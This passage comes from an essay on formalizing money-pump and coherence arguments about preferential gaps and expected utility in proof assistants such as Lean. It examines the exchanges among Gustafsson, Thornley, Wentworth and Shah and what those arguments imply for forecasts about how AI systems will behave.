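def MayLose  c t := ∃ x, Ends c t x ∧ ∃ y ∈ results t, Better y x
def MustLose c t := ∀ x, Ends c t x → ∃ y ∈ results t, Better y x
```

An agent that chooses at random across gaps may lose in the Single-Souring Money Pump, but it doesn't have to.

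Both definitions count it as a loss whenever the agent could have had something it prefers. Gustafsson's unexploitability premise is narrower, since it covers only sourings of what the agent would get by refusing every offer. A formal version of it therefore also needs a souring relation and a marked path on which the agent refuses every offer. For example, an agent with the cyclic preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A that has to pick one of the three always loses under the two broader definitions, even though nobody has charged it anything.

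Gustafsson supports the narrow definition with an infinite tree. An exploiter keeps offering the agent more money, but takes it all back, plus a fee, if the agent never stops. Wherever the agent stops, it could have had more by stopping later, so any agent that likes money loses in the broad sense, even if it maximizes expected utility. It can still avoid paying for what it could have kept. The `Tree` type excludes this case because Lean builds each tree in finitely many steps.

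### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence "unexploitable agents maximize expected utility" can mean at least three things. For an agent whose rule c never allows a loss, they are:

```lean
-- uncompiled sketch
def TreeByTree  := ∀ t x, Ends c t x → ∃ u, Respects u R ∧ Best u t x
def OneUtility  := ∃ u, Respects u R ∧ ∀ t x, Ends c t x → Best u t x
def Conditional := Forgetful c → OtherPremises c R → ∀ x y, R x y ∨ R y x
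```

`Respects u R` means that u gives x a higher number than y whenever x ≻ y, and `Best u t x` means that nothing in t has higher utility than x. Without the first condition, a utility function that gives every outcome the same number would make every choice optimal, so the first two claims would be true even of an agent that threw everything away.

The tree-by-tree claim is true if there are finitely many outcomes, no chance events, and transitive preferences. Suppose the agent could finish with x. Its rule never allows a loss, so nothing in the tree is better than x. We can rank x above everything else in the tree, apart from outcomes the agent finds exactly as good. This can't create a cycle, because a cycle would require something in the tree to be better than x. We can extend this ranking to a complete one and number the outcomes from the bottom up.

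With chance events, u has to respect the agent's preferences between lotteries, and the claim needs more conditions. As in the pizza example, the claim holds for finite trees if the gaps come from disagreement between finitely many utility functions, the agent can randomize, and no mixture of plans dominates the one it chose. If the agent can't randomize, the claim can fail, as it did for the street vendor who stocked newspapers. It also fails for Machina's mother, who prefers a coin toss to giving the treat to either child outright, because no utility function over who gets the treat respects that preference.

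Even within one tree, different plans may need different utility functions. Suppose one utility function gives X, Y and Z the values 1, 0 and 0.7, and a second gives them 0, 1 and 0.7. None of the three dominates another, and no mixture of two dominates the third. But X maximizes a weighted average of the two functions only if the first has at least 70 per cent of the weight, and Y only if the first has at most 30 per cent.

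The one-utility claim differs from the tree-by-tree claim only in placing "there is a utility function" before "for every tree" instead of after it. Each tree may have a utility function that works for it even if no single function works for every tree. Three outcomes are enough to refute the one-utility claim. Let A ≻ A⁻, with a gap between B and each of them, and suppose the agent takes only branches that still contain an outcome that nothing in the original tree beats.

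1. Every finite tree contains such an outcome at the start, and each allowed move keeps at least one within reach. The agent therefore finishes with one, and never loses.
2. In a direct choice between A and B, the rule allows both, so u(A) = u(B).
3. In a direct choice between A⁻ and B, it also allows both, so u(A⁻) = u(B).
4. But A ≻ A⁻, so u(A) > u(A⁻), which contradicts steps 2 and 3.

The rule depends on the past, since an agent that gave up A to reach the choice between B and A⁻ must take B, whereas an agent that starts there may take either. Petersen gave a similar refutation in the discussion of his results. If an agent may take A⁺ or B from the options A⁺, A and B, a complete ranking must rank A⁺ and B equally. Under that ranking, the agent would always take B⁺ from A⁺, B and B⁺, but in fact it may take A⁺.

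This change in the order of the quantifiers explains much of the disagreement. Wentworth made the tree-by-tree claim when he objected to Petersen that an agent, once it has picked a plan, acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The complete class theorem is also tree-by-tree, because it allows a different set of probabilities for each decision problem. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley denies that an agent with gaps can be represented as an expected utility maximizer, but he means that no single utility function covers all its choices, which is compatible with Wentworth's claim.

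The difference is easy to state but may be hard to observe, because an agent's whole life could be one large decision tree. Checking the one-utility claim against behaviour requires knowing what the agent would do in trees it hasn't faced, or at least seeing it choose from many sets of options. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that when the researcher can't pick those sets, testing whether the choices fit a single preference relation becomes computationally hard once the relation may be incomplete.

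### A short theorem about completeness

The remaining claim is conditional: given separability and some further premises, completeness follows. One version has a very short proof, based on Gustafsson's Dual-Souring Money Pump. With the egg (A), the album (B) and the same sourings and gaps as in the Precaution Money Pump, the agent first picks one of two further choices:

- between A⁻ and B, or
- between A and B⁻.

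Suppose the agent's rule is forgetful and allows either option in a direct choice across a gap. If the agent goes to the first pair, it may end up with A⁻ when it could have had A. If it goes to the second, it may end up with B⁻ when it could have had B. So every rule of this kind allows a loss. Gustafsson assumes that each gap survives some souring of either option. Given that assumption, an agent whose rule is forgetful, allows either option across a gap and never allows a loss must have complete preferences.

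This is a theorem about dominated strategies, and it needs all of its premises. For each one, there is an agent with gaps that satisfies the others:

| Premise dropped | Counter-model |
|---|---|
| The rule is forgetful | An agent that heads for an outcome nothing in the original tree beats |
| The rule allows either option across a gap | An agent that always settles egg-or-album choices in favour of the album |
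| The rule never allows a loss | An agent that picks at random across gaps |
| Gaps survive souring | An expected utility maximizer whose ties we relabel as gaps |

The theorem shows that the agent may lose, not that it must. Gustafsson doesn't regard the tree as a plausible way to exploit anyone, for the same reason as with the Single-Souring Money Pump. The theorem also assumes that the agent is forgetful, which an agent following Thornley's policy is not.

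### Gustafsson's premises as hypotheses

Gustafsson's own argument for completeness aims higher. He wants to show that rationality requires the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. To formalize this, let `ok` be the rule that allows exactly the choices that are not irrational. His argument then has two parts:

```lean
-- uncompiled sketch
theorem precaution (sep : Separable ok) (either : EitherAcrossGap ok R)
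    (single : SingleSouringIrrational ok R)
    (future : FutureChoiceIndependent ok)
    (decomp : RationalDecomposition ok) : Precaution ok R

theorem completeness (prec : Precaution ok R) (back : BackwardInduction ok)
    (unexp : Unexploitable ok R) (invuln : Invulnerable ok R)
    (sour : GapsSurviveSouring R) : ∀ x y, R x y ∨ R y x
```

Each name in brackets is a premise, and each capitalized term would need its own definition. Li and colleagues used the same method in their Lean work on utility. If someone later proves a premise, the theorem that uses it doesn't have to change. Here, a formalizer could start by assuming precaution, check that completeness follows, and then try to derive precaution from the premises behind it.

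Thornley's contrast between theorems and money-pump arguments then disappears. A valid money-pump argument is also a theorem, with its assumptions in the "if" clause, as the axioms are in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

To express the premise of future-choice independence, the formal model has to represent the agent's actual later choices separately from the ones `ok` allows. Assuming backward induction everywhere, rather than only at points the agent can reach without irrationality, would simplify the proof but give a weaker theorem than Gustafsson's.

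A prover can then run three tests.

**Do the premises entail completeness?** The derivation of precaution fails without `either`, which is not among the ten premises that Gustafsson lists. He concludes from separability that, in the Single-Souring Money Pump, it can't be irrational for an agent holding B to take A⁻. But separability implies only that the rest of the tree makes no difference to whether that choice is rational. Suppose rationality required every agent to choose the album whenever the choice is between the egg and the album. This requirement depends only on the options ahead, so it satisfies separability. Agents who obey it never pay for what they could have kept, and the other listed premises also hold, yet these agents' preferences are incomplete.

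The missing premise is that an agent with a preference gap between two options may choose either. Gustafsson clearly accepts this, and earlier in the book he states a rule that implies it, so adding it repairs the proof. The counter-model also barely undermines forecasts about AI, because an agent that always settles its gaps the same way acts as if its preferences were complete.

The premises are consistent, because an expected utility maximizer that plans by backward induction and prefers some outcomes to others satisfies all of them. The example needs at least one strict preference to rule out the possibility that only agents indifferent to everything satisfy the premises.

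To test whether each premise is needed, the prover drops one at a time and looks for an agent with preference gaps that satisfies the rest. Isabelle's Nitpick tool searches for small counter-models automatically. Gustafsson supplies a counter-model for separability. He grants that his argument fails if rationality requires agents to follow their plans unless they prefer not to, which he calls the Conservative Approach. For rational decomposition, the model to formalize is Rabinowicz's agent that is undecided between two orderings.

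The test may also find redundant premises. Gustafsson still lists separability as a premise when he assumes precaution outright, but separability then appears unnecessary, because precaution already applies at every choice point whatever came before.

### The contract claim as a conjecture

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that a system with gaps can do better by completing its preferences at random before it starts trading. They leave several choices open, which a formal statement has to fix:

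- *Offers.* As in the pizza example, each offer is for a random state in exchange for whatever the system holds. The probabilities of the offers don't depend on what the system holds, and every combination of starting state and later offers is possible.
- *Original behaviour.* The system accepts an offer only if it prefers the new state.
- *Contracts.* Before it knows its starting state, the system draws a complete ranking at random and follows it from then on. Every ranking it might draw keeps all its strict preferences, but may contain ties.
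- *Beliefs.* One set of probabilities applies throughout, and it is correct.
- *Improvement.* A contract improves on the original behaviour if its effect on the final state is to move some probability from states to others that the system originally preferred to them, and to do nothing else.

The conjecture is that an improving contract exists for any finite set of states, any positive number of offers, and any transitive strict preferences with X⁺ ≻ X and a gap between Y and each of X and X⁺.

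With these choices, the conjecture is true:

1. Suppose no contract is an improvement. The separation argument behind the complete class theorem then gives each state s a number f(s), such that f is higher for preferred states and no contract raises the average of f in the final state.
2. One possible contract is to rank the states by f. The system then ends up with the highest value of f among its starting state and everything it was offered. No other way of trading can beat that.
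3. The original system sometimes does worse. Since f(X⁺) > f(X), either f(Y) > f(X) or f(X⁺) > f(Y). In the first case, the system does worse if it starts with X and every offer is for Y, because it refuses them all. In the second, it does worse if it starts with Y and every offer is for X⁺.
4. So ranking the states by f raises the average of f, which contradicts step 1.

Because the proof compares whole sequences of offers, effects on later trades don't undermine it.

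Changing the setup can break the proof. If some swaps are impossible, step 3 fails. If offers are for particular swaps, step 2 fails, because a worse state may give access to a better swap later. Thornley's example with two equally likely sequences of offers falls outside the conjecture for a similar reason, since the next offer depends on what the agent took. His example is therefore compatible with the theorem.

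Like the informal argument, the theorem is about designing short-sighted systems, not about agents that already plan over whole sequences.

### How the formal statement can go wrong

If the formalizer made Ω finite, as both formal versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem do, a proof assistant would accept a proof of completeness that contains no money pump. If there is a gap between A and B, the souring premise implies that there is also a gap between B and some A⁻ that is worse than A, then between B and some A⁻⁻ that is worse still, and so on forever. A finite set can't contain such a sequence unless preferences form a cycle. Acyclic preferences with gaps therefore can't satisfy the premise, and completeness follows. To avoid this, the formalizer can allow infinitely many outcomes or assume only the few sourings that the argument uses. Checking whether any agent with a gap satisfies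 the souring premise would expose the mistake.

With chance events, the definition of dominance can cause a similar problem. Suppose one gamble dominates another if it gives a preferred result in some state and a dispreferred result in none. Consider four gambles on a coin toss:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B⁻ |
| G₂ | A⁻ | A |
| G₃ | B | A⁻ |
| G₄ | B⁻ | B |

G₁ dominates G₂, because A is better than A⁻ and there is a gap between B⁻ and A. Likewise, G₂ dominates G₃, G₃ dominates G₄, and G₄ dominates G₁. An agent that must take one of them pursues a dominated strategy whichever it takes, purely because of the definition. Requiring the dominating gamble to be at least as good in every state removes the cycle.

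That still leaves a choice between comparing gambles state by state and comparing only the chances of each result. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* shows that the two approaches can conflict. Stochastic dominance requires an agent to prefer the closed box with the extra dollar. Under the rival principle, Statewise Maximality, an agent need not disprefer a gamble if the gamble is certain not to give it a result it disprefers, so it may take the other box.

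Completeness can also enter through a definition. In Parsert's Isabelle file, it is part of a bundled assumption called `rational_preference`, so the lemmas don't mention it by name. One lemma is that if two lotteries are each at least as good as a third, any mixture of them is too. The proof uses completeness to split into two cases, depending on which of the two lotteries is at least as good as the other. But transitivity and independence are enough, since replacing each lottery in the mixture with the third one never improves it. Anyone who wanted to use the lemma for agents with incomplete preferences would have to prove it again without assuming completeness.

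In Lean, declaring a `LinearOrder` on the outcomes and using it as the preference relation has the same effect, as does giving the agent a real-valued score for each outcome. A less obvious case is a choice rule that always returns exactly one branch. Such a rule fixes a single answer to every direct choice, so a formalizer can't express the premise that the agent may take either option when there is a preference gap between them.

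If a formalizer starts from strict preference and defines "at least as good" as "not worse", every gap in the agent's preferences becomes indifference. For three labelled outcomes, there are 29 possible preference relations that are transitive and rank each outcome as at least as good as itself. Thirteen are complete. Of the other 16, ten become complete and stay transitive when gaps are read as ties. In the remaining six, the agent prefers one outcome to another and has a gap between the third and both of them, as with A, A⁻ and B. The mistaken definition makes these six relations complete but intransitive, so a proof about them would test transitivity instead of completeness.

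The `Tree` type also contains a hidden premise, because it includes every combination of outcomes. Gustafsson discusses a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only options, because staying would then be cowardly. If each outcome includes the alternatives to it, "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome" can never be an option alongside mountaineering. Yet `Tree Ω` contains a tree that offers that choice. Gustafsson instead describes the outcomes in terms of cowardice, which makes the choice possible, but he still counts the possibility of each money pump as a substantial assumption. A formal version should state this assumption as a hypothesis about which trees an agent could face.

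## Which disagreements remain once the statements are formal?

In the Lean definitions, `Ω` is a type of outcomes and `R` is a relation between them. The same proof is valid whether the outcomes are cups of coffee, bank balances or complete histories of the universe. To apply a theorem to a person or a machine, someone has to decide what `Ω` and `R` stand for, and much of the disagreement over coherence is about that decision.

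### Outcomes and whole histories

Shah objects that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For any policy, however foolish, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to a complete history if the agent does what the policy prescribes at every point in it, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy guarantees a utility of 1, the maximum, so the policy maximizes expected utility.

If outcomes are whole histories, premise 1 of the coherence argument is therefore true of behaviour, but only because there are no agents for it to exclude. The conclusion is also true, but it is equally true of a rock, so it does not imply that a system is goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains being goal-directed as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed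 behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but objects that it misses an important connection between the axioms and having goals.

Wentworth replied that whole histories are an uninteresting choice of outcome. A coherence theorem starts from some notion of resources or results, and it has content if we care about those resources for independent reasons. For example, a bacterium looking for food has limited energy, so a theorem about using energy efficiently makes predictions about the bacterium that could turn out to be false.

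Shah largely agreed. He accepted that the theorems have content once someone specifies a resource and assumes that the agent doesn't care how the resource gets used. He was objecting to a more abstract argument, which infers that a system is dangerous from its intelligence alone, with no assumption about what the system cares about.

A later critic of Shah's essay argued that training supplies the missing step, because reinforcement learning that scores a system on its results will penalize circular strategies and so remove any preference for circular histories. Another commenter replied that this argument combines two claims, that training makes a system care about results and that a competent system that cares about results will behave in certain ways. The reply seems right. The first claim may well be true of many systems, but it is about training, and no coherence theorem implies it.

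### Removing a cycle by relabelling

Describing outcomes as whole histories makes the theory too permissive, but describing only the final state can leave out things that people reasonably care about, such as whether they kept a promise. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain.

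The philosopher John Broome had proposed a slightly different rule, under which outcomes are distinct if and only if rationality permits a preference between them. Gustafsson objects in his book that rationality might require a preferential gap between two outcomes because they are so different, and Broome's rule would then treat them as the same. The two rules agree if rationality requires completeness, because a rational agent that isn't indifferent between two outcomes must then prefer one of them. Gustafsson's version therefore lets him argue for completeness without assuming it.

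His traveller shows what such a rule does. If we describe the outcomes only by where the traveller goes, the preferences form a cycle:

Home ≻ Rome ≻ Mountains ≻ Home.

Suppose the traveller is at home, and an exploiter uses the Upfront Money Pump. The traveller can pay a dollar to stay at home and hear no more offers. If the traveller declines, the exploiter offers Rome and then mountaineering. The traveller would accept mountaineering at the end, so would accept Rome before that, and therefore pays the dollar.

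But the traveller thinks that staying at home to avoid the mountains is cowardly, and that staying at home instead of going to Rome isn't. If these are different outcomes, the cycle disappears:

Home ≻ Rome ≻ Mountains ≻ Home as a coward.

Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit all three choices. The dollar is no longer a loss either, because the traveller could have stayed at home for free only by turning down the mountains, and likes that outcome least. If paying to avoid the offer is also cowardly, the traveller doesn't pay and goes to Rome.

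The relabelling has a testable consequence. Under Gustafsson's rule, the relevant difference is cowardice, not which alternative was on offer. Staying at home rather than mountaineering could involve no cowardice, for instance if the traveller has already climbed the same mountain many times. A traveller who stays at home in that case never had cyclic preferences. One who still chooses the mountains does have cyclic preferences, which the exploiter can use.

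The coffee drinker is a problem for the rule. If rationality requires indifference between cups that taste the same, the rule counts a cup with one lump of sugar as the same outcome as a cup with two, and two lumps as the same outcome as three, although one and three taste different. Gustafsson replies that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, because the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three and the cup with two does not.

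Applying the rule requires a view about what a rational agent may care about. Broome argued that the axioms rule nothing out without some such limit, but that any limit conflicts with the view, associated with David Hume, that basic desires can't be irrational. A proof assistant could accept the limit as a hypothesis but couldn't check whether it is correct. Developers could also train a system that doesn't respect the limit. It might care, for its own sake, about whether it kept to a plan, which Gustafsson thinks no rational agent would do.

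### Four meanings of "preference"

The construction with utilities of 1 and 0 fits a utility function to an agent's behavior. That function need not match the agent's preferences, and whether behavior and preferences differ at all depends on what a preference is.

| What it means to prefer X to Y | Status of completeness |
|---|---|
| The agent reliably chooses X when offered both | True by definition, if mixed choices count as indifference |
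| The agent's choices follow a wider pattern, including how they change when X or Y gets slightly better or worse | False of some agents |
| The agent would rank X above Y if it compared them | Demanding, because every comparison must reach a verdict |
| An observer's model of the agent ranks X above Y | A choice made by whoever builds the model |

The meaning in the top row appeals to people who want preferences to be observable, and some defenders of coherence theorems treat any other meaning as a confusion. It makes completeness true by definition, but premise 1 is still false because the counter-model now violates transitivity instead. An agent that sometimes picks the egg and sometimes the album, and does the same when the egg costs a dollar, would count as indifferent in both cases. But it prefers the free egg to the one that costs a dollar, so its preferences aren't transitive. No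 utility function fits them, even if the agent uses Thornley's policy and never ends up with less than it could have had.

*There are no coherence theorems* uses an agent's wider pattern of choices to identify its preferences. One commenter asked how adopting a policy of keeping the album instead of taking the egg minus a dollar differs from coming to prefer the album. Thornley answered that the two are the same if a preference is just a reliable choice. But a preference might also require the agent to make the album more likely and the egg minus a dollar less likely when it can. An agent can follow the policy without doing that.

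The commenter suspected that such an agent would be vulnerable to lotteries, and an example supports this. The agent's two utility functions both assign 100 to the egg, but one assigns 50 to the album and the other assigns 150. The agent gives up the egg and then chooses between two lotteries. One gives a 10 per cent chance of the album and the other a 90 per cent chance, and both otherwise give the egg minus a dollar. The policy permits the 10 per cent lottery because the agent has a gap between that lottery and the egg.

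But the agent could have done better by randomizing at the start. If it kept the egg with probability 8/9 and otherwise went on to the 90 per cent lottery, it would have had the same 10 per cent chance of the album and only a 1 in 90 chance of losing the dollar. Both utility functions favour this plan. An agent that can randomize must therefore compare its options with the random plans it passed up as well as the single options it turned down. Petersen's rule does this if random plans count among the agent's plans.

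Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to reach a mental ranking. An agent then has a gap between two options only if it would find, on comparing them, that neither ranks at least as high as the other. Completeness is therefore a substantive claim about how a mind works. It is hard to check from outside, because an agent that has to choose will pick something whether or not it ranked the options. The definition also excludes systems that never rank anything. A program that always bets a fifth of its wealth may have no preferences in this sense, even if it performs well.

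If preferences belong to an observer's model, we can judge that model only by how simple it is and how well it predicts. A utility function over whole histories always fits, but it is useless for prediction, because writing it down requires already knowing what the agent will do. A short utility function that predicts choices in new situations would be useful, but none of the theorems cited for premise 1 shows that a capable agent must have one. The exchange between Petersen and Wentworth about whether gaps persist is partly about which kind of model to use, so a proof could not fully settle it.

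### From irrational preferences to forecasts about AI

Gustafsson's invulnerability premise makes the chance of meeting a money pump irrelevant to whether an agent is rational, because he holds that there is no such thing as rational luck. His argument therefore doesn't show that an agent with cyclic preferences will be exploited, or that it will change those preferences. He also says the argument isn't meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones are likely to do harm.

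A forecast that advanced AI will lack certain preferences depends on three claims he leaves out: the likely losses are large enough to justify a repair, someone or something will make the repair, and the repair will turn the system into an expected utility maximizer.

The last of these conditions is easy to miss. AI Impacts imagines a creature that doesn't mind whether it trades blue balls for a red one at any rate from ten to fifteen blue balls. AI Impacts expects that if the creature became more coherent, it would settle on a rate of about twelve. Without a fixed rate, the creature could lose three blue balls by giving fourteen for a red one and then trading it back for eleven. It could also prevent that loss by remembering that it gave fourteen and refusing to take fewer in return. Either remedy works, but only the fixed rate makes the creature's preferences complete.

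Each repair has drawbacks. Commenters on Thornley's post pointed out that producing consistent scores for everything takes a lot of effort, so a shortcut may be better overall, and that his policy requires memory. If the agent knows the decision tree in advance, it may need little memory, because it can choose an aim at the start and remember only that. In a long life full of unexpected offers, a fixed set of prices could be less demanding.

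Losing money might not prompt an agent to repair its preferences. An agent that pays to go round a cycle of exchanges could conclude that losing money is good, since it liked every exchange. Developers might step in, but AI Impacts doubts that coherence would be a separate motive for them, because they would mainly want the system's preferences to match their own.

Defenders of the forecast can reply that examples with exploiters only illustrate a common kind of waste. AI Impacts compares an incoherent agent to two people who take turns driving towards different places, and to a company that rotates through three chief executives who disagree about everything. In both cases, their efforts can cancel out without anyone exploiting them. This is probably the best reason to expect pressure towards coherence even if money pumps never occur. It applies most clearly to agents that keep undoing their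 own work, and much less to an agent that has a preferential gap, picks a plan and carries it out.

Real systems will also make small mistakes, so a forecast should not depend on them avoiding every dominated strategy. Wentworth said that he knew of no theorems about approximate coherence, and a commenter then sketched one. Suppose the agent can randomize, and no available policy beats its policy by more than ε in every state. Then for some probabilities of the states, the agent's policy comes within ε of the highest expected utility. The street vendor's newspapers pay 0.4 in sun and in rain, and a coin toss between ice cream and umbrellas averages 0.5 in each. If sun and rain are equally likely, the newspapers fall 0.1 short of the highest expected utility.

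The proof uses the same separation argument as the complete class theorem and also assumes that the agent already has utilities. It therefore makes the inference about probabilities more robust but gives no reason to expect complete preferences.

### What to call a theorem

Much of the reaction to Thornley's post was about its title, and this part of the disagreement is only about what "coherence theorem" means. Thornley used the term only for a theorem of the kind that premise 1 describes. Several critics used it more loosely, for any result stating that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has some kind of consistency. The Dutch book theorem is a coherence theorem only in the looser sense.

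One critic said that the same reasoning would support a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems". Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a single ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Arrow's result is still a theorem even though people dispute the conditions.

The comparison counts against Thornley's remark that money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions and so don't establish theorems. Shah similarly pointed out in the discussion that theorems usually have the form "suppose X, then Y". Thornley replied that "if James is a bachelor, then James is unmarried" is true whether or not James is a bachelor, so stating it doesn't assume that he is one. Their positions are compatible, because a conditional can be a theorem even though its "then" clause isn't one on its own.

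The comparison with Arrow's theorem doesn't defend premise 1, which doesn't state completeness as a condition. In approval voting, voters mark every candidate they find acceptable without ranking them, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Someone who cited Arrow as proof that every voting method violates his conditions would be making a substantive mathematical mistake.

Shah also offered a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for switching from any possible world to any other, and no loop of switches costs it money overall. If it would pay to go from world A to world B, and from B to C, then someone would have to pay it to go from C back to A, or the loop would cost it money. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but pointed out that it rules out only cycles.

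Shah's theorem allows some gaps in the agent's preferences, although he thought it assumed completeness because the agent has a price for every switch. An agent could demand $50 to give up the egg for the album and $50 to give up the album for the egg, and do the same when the egg comes with a dollar less. It would not lose money on any loop of switches, but no utility function over these outcomes could explain why it refuses a free swap in both directions. The agent meets Shah's condition for avoiding money pumps without being an expected utility maximizer, so his example supports Thornley's main claim.

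Yudkowsky replied to Thornley with an argument for the missing axioms. Whenever an agent can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump, and an agent with no preference shouldn't object. He thought this, combined with a standard pump against cycles and the complete class theorem, produced a coherence theorem. His argument works against an agent that accepts every swap it has no preference against, as the Single-Souring Money Pump shows. But an agent can lack a preference and still refuse a swap, as Thornley's policy sometimes requires. The two sides assume different things about how agents behave, so their disagreement isn't verbal. Even if Yudkowsky were right about completeness, the complete class theorem would still assume part of the theory he wants to derive.

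Shah and Thornley ended up agreeing about the mathematics but not about how serious it was to omit some of a theorem's conditions when summarizing it. Shah argued that any summary in English leaves out some conditions, and that authors should keep the ones their readers might dispute. He would stress the assumption that the AI has goals at all. Thornley answered that completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish, so a summary can't leave them out. His appendix quotes one source as saying that "any agent without a consistent utility function is exploitable in some sense", which is false without further conditions. He suspects that claims like this kept safety researchers from considering incomplete preferences as a way to build agents that accept shutdown.
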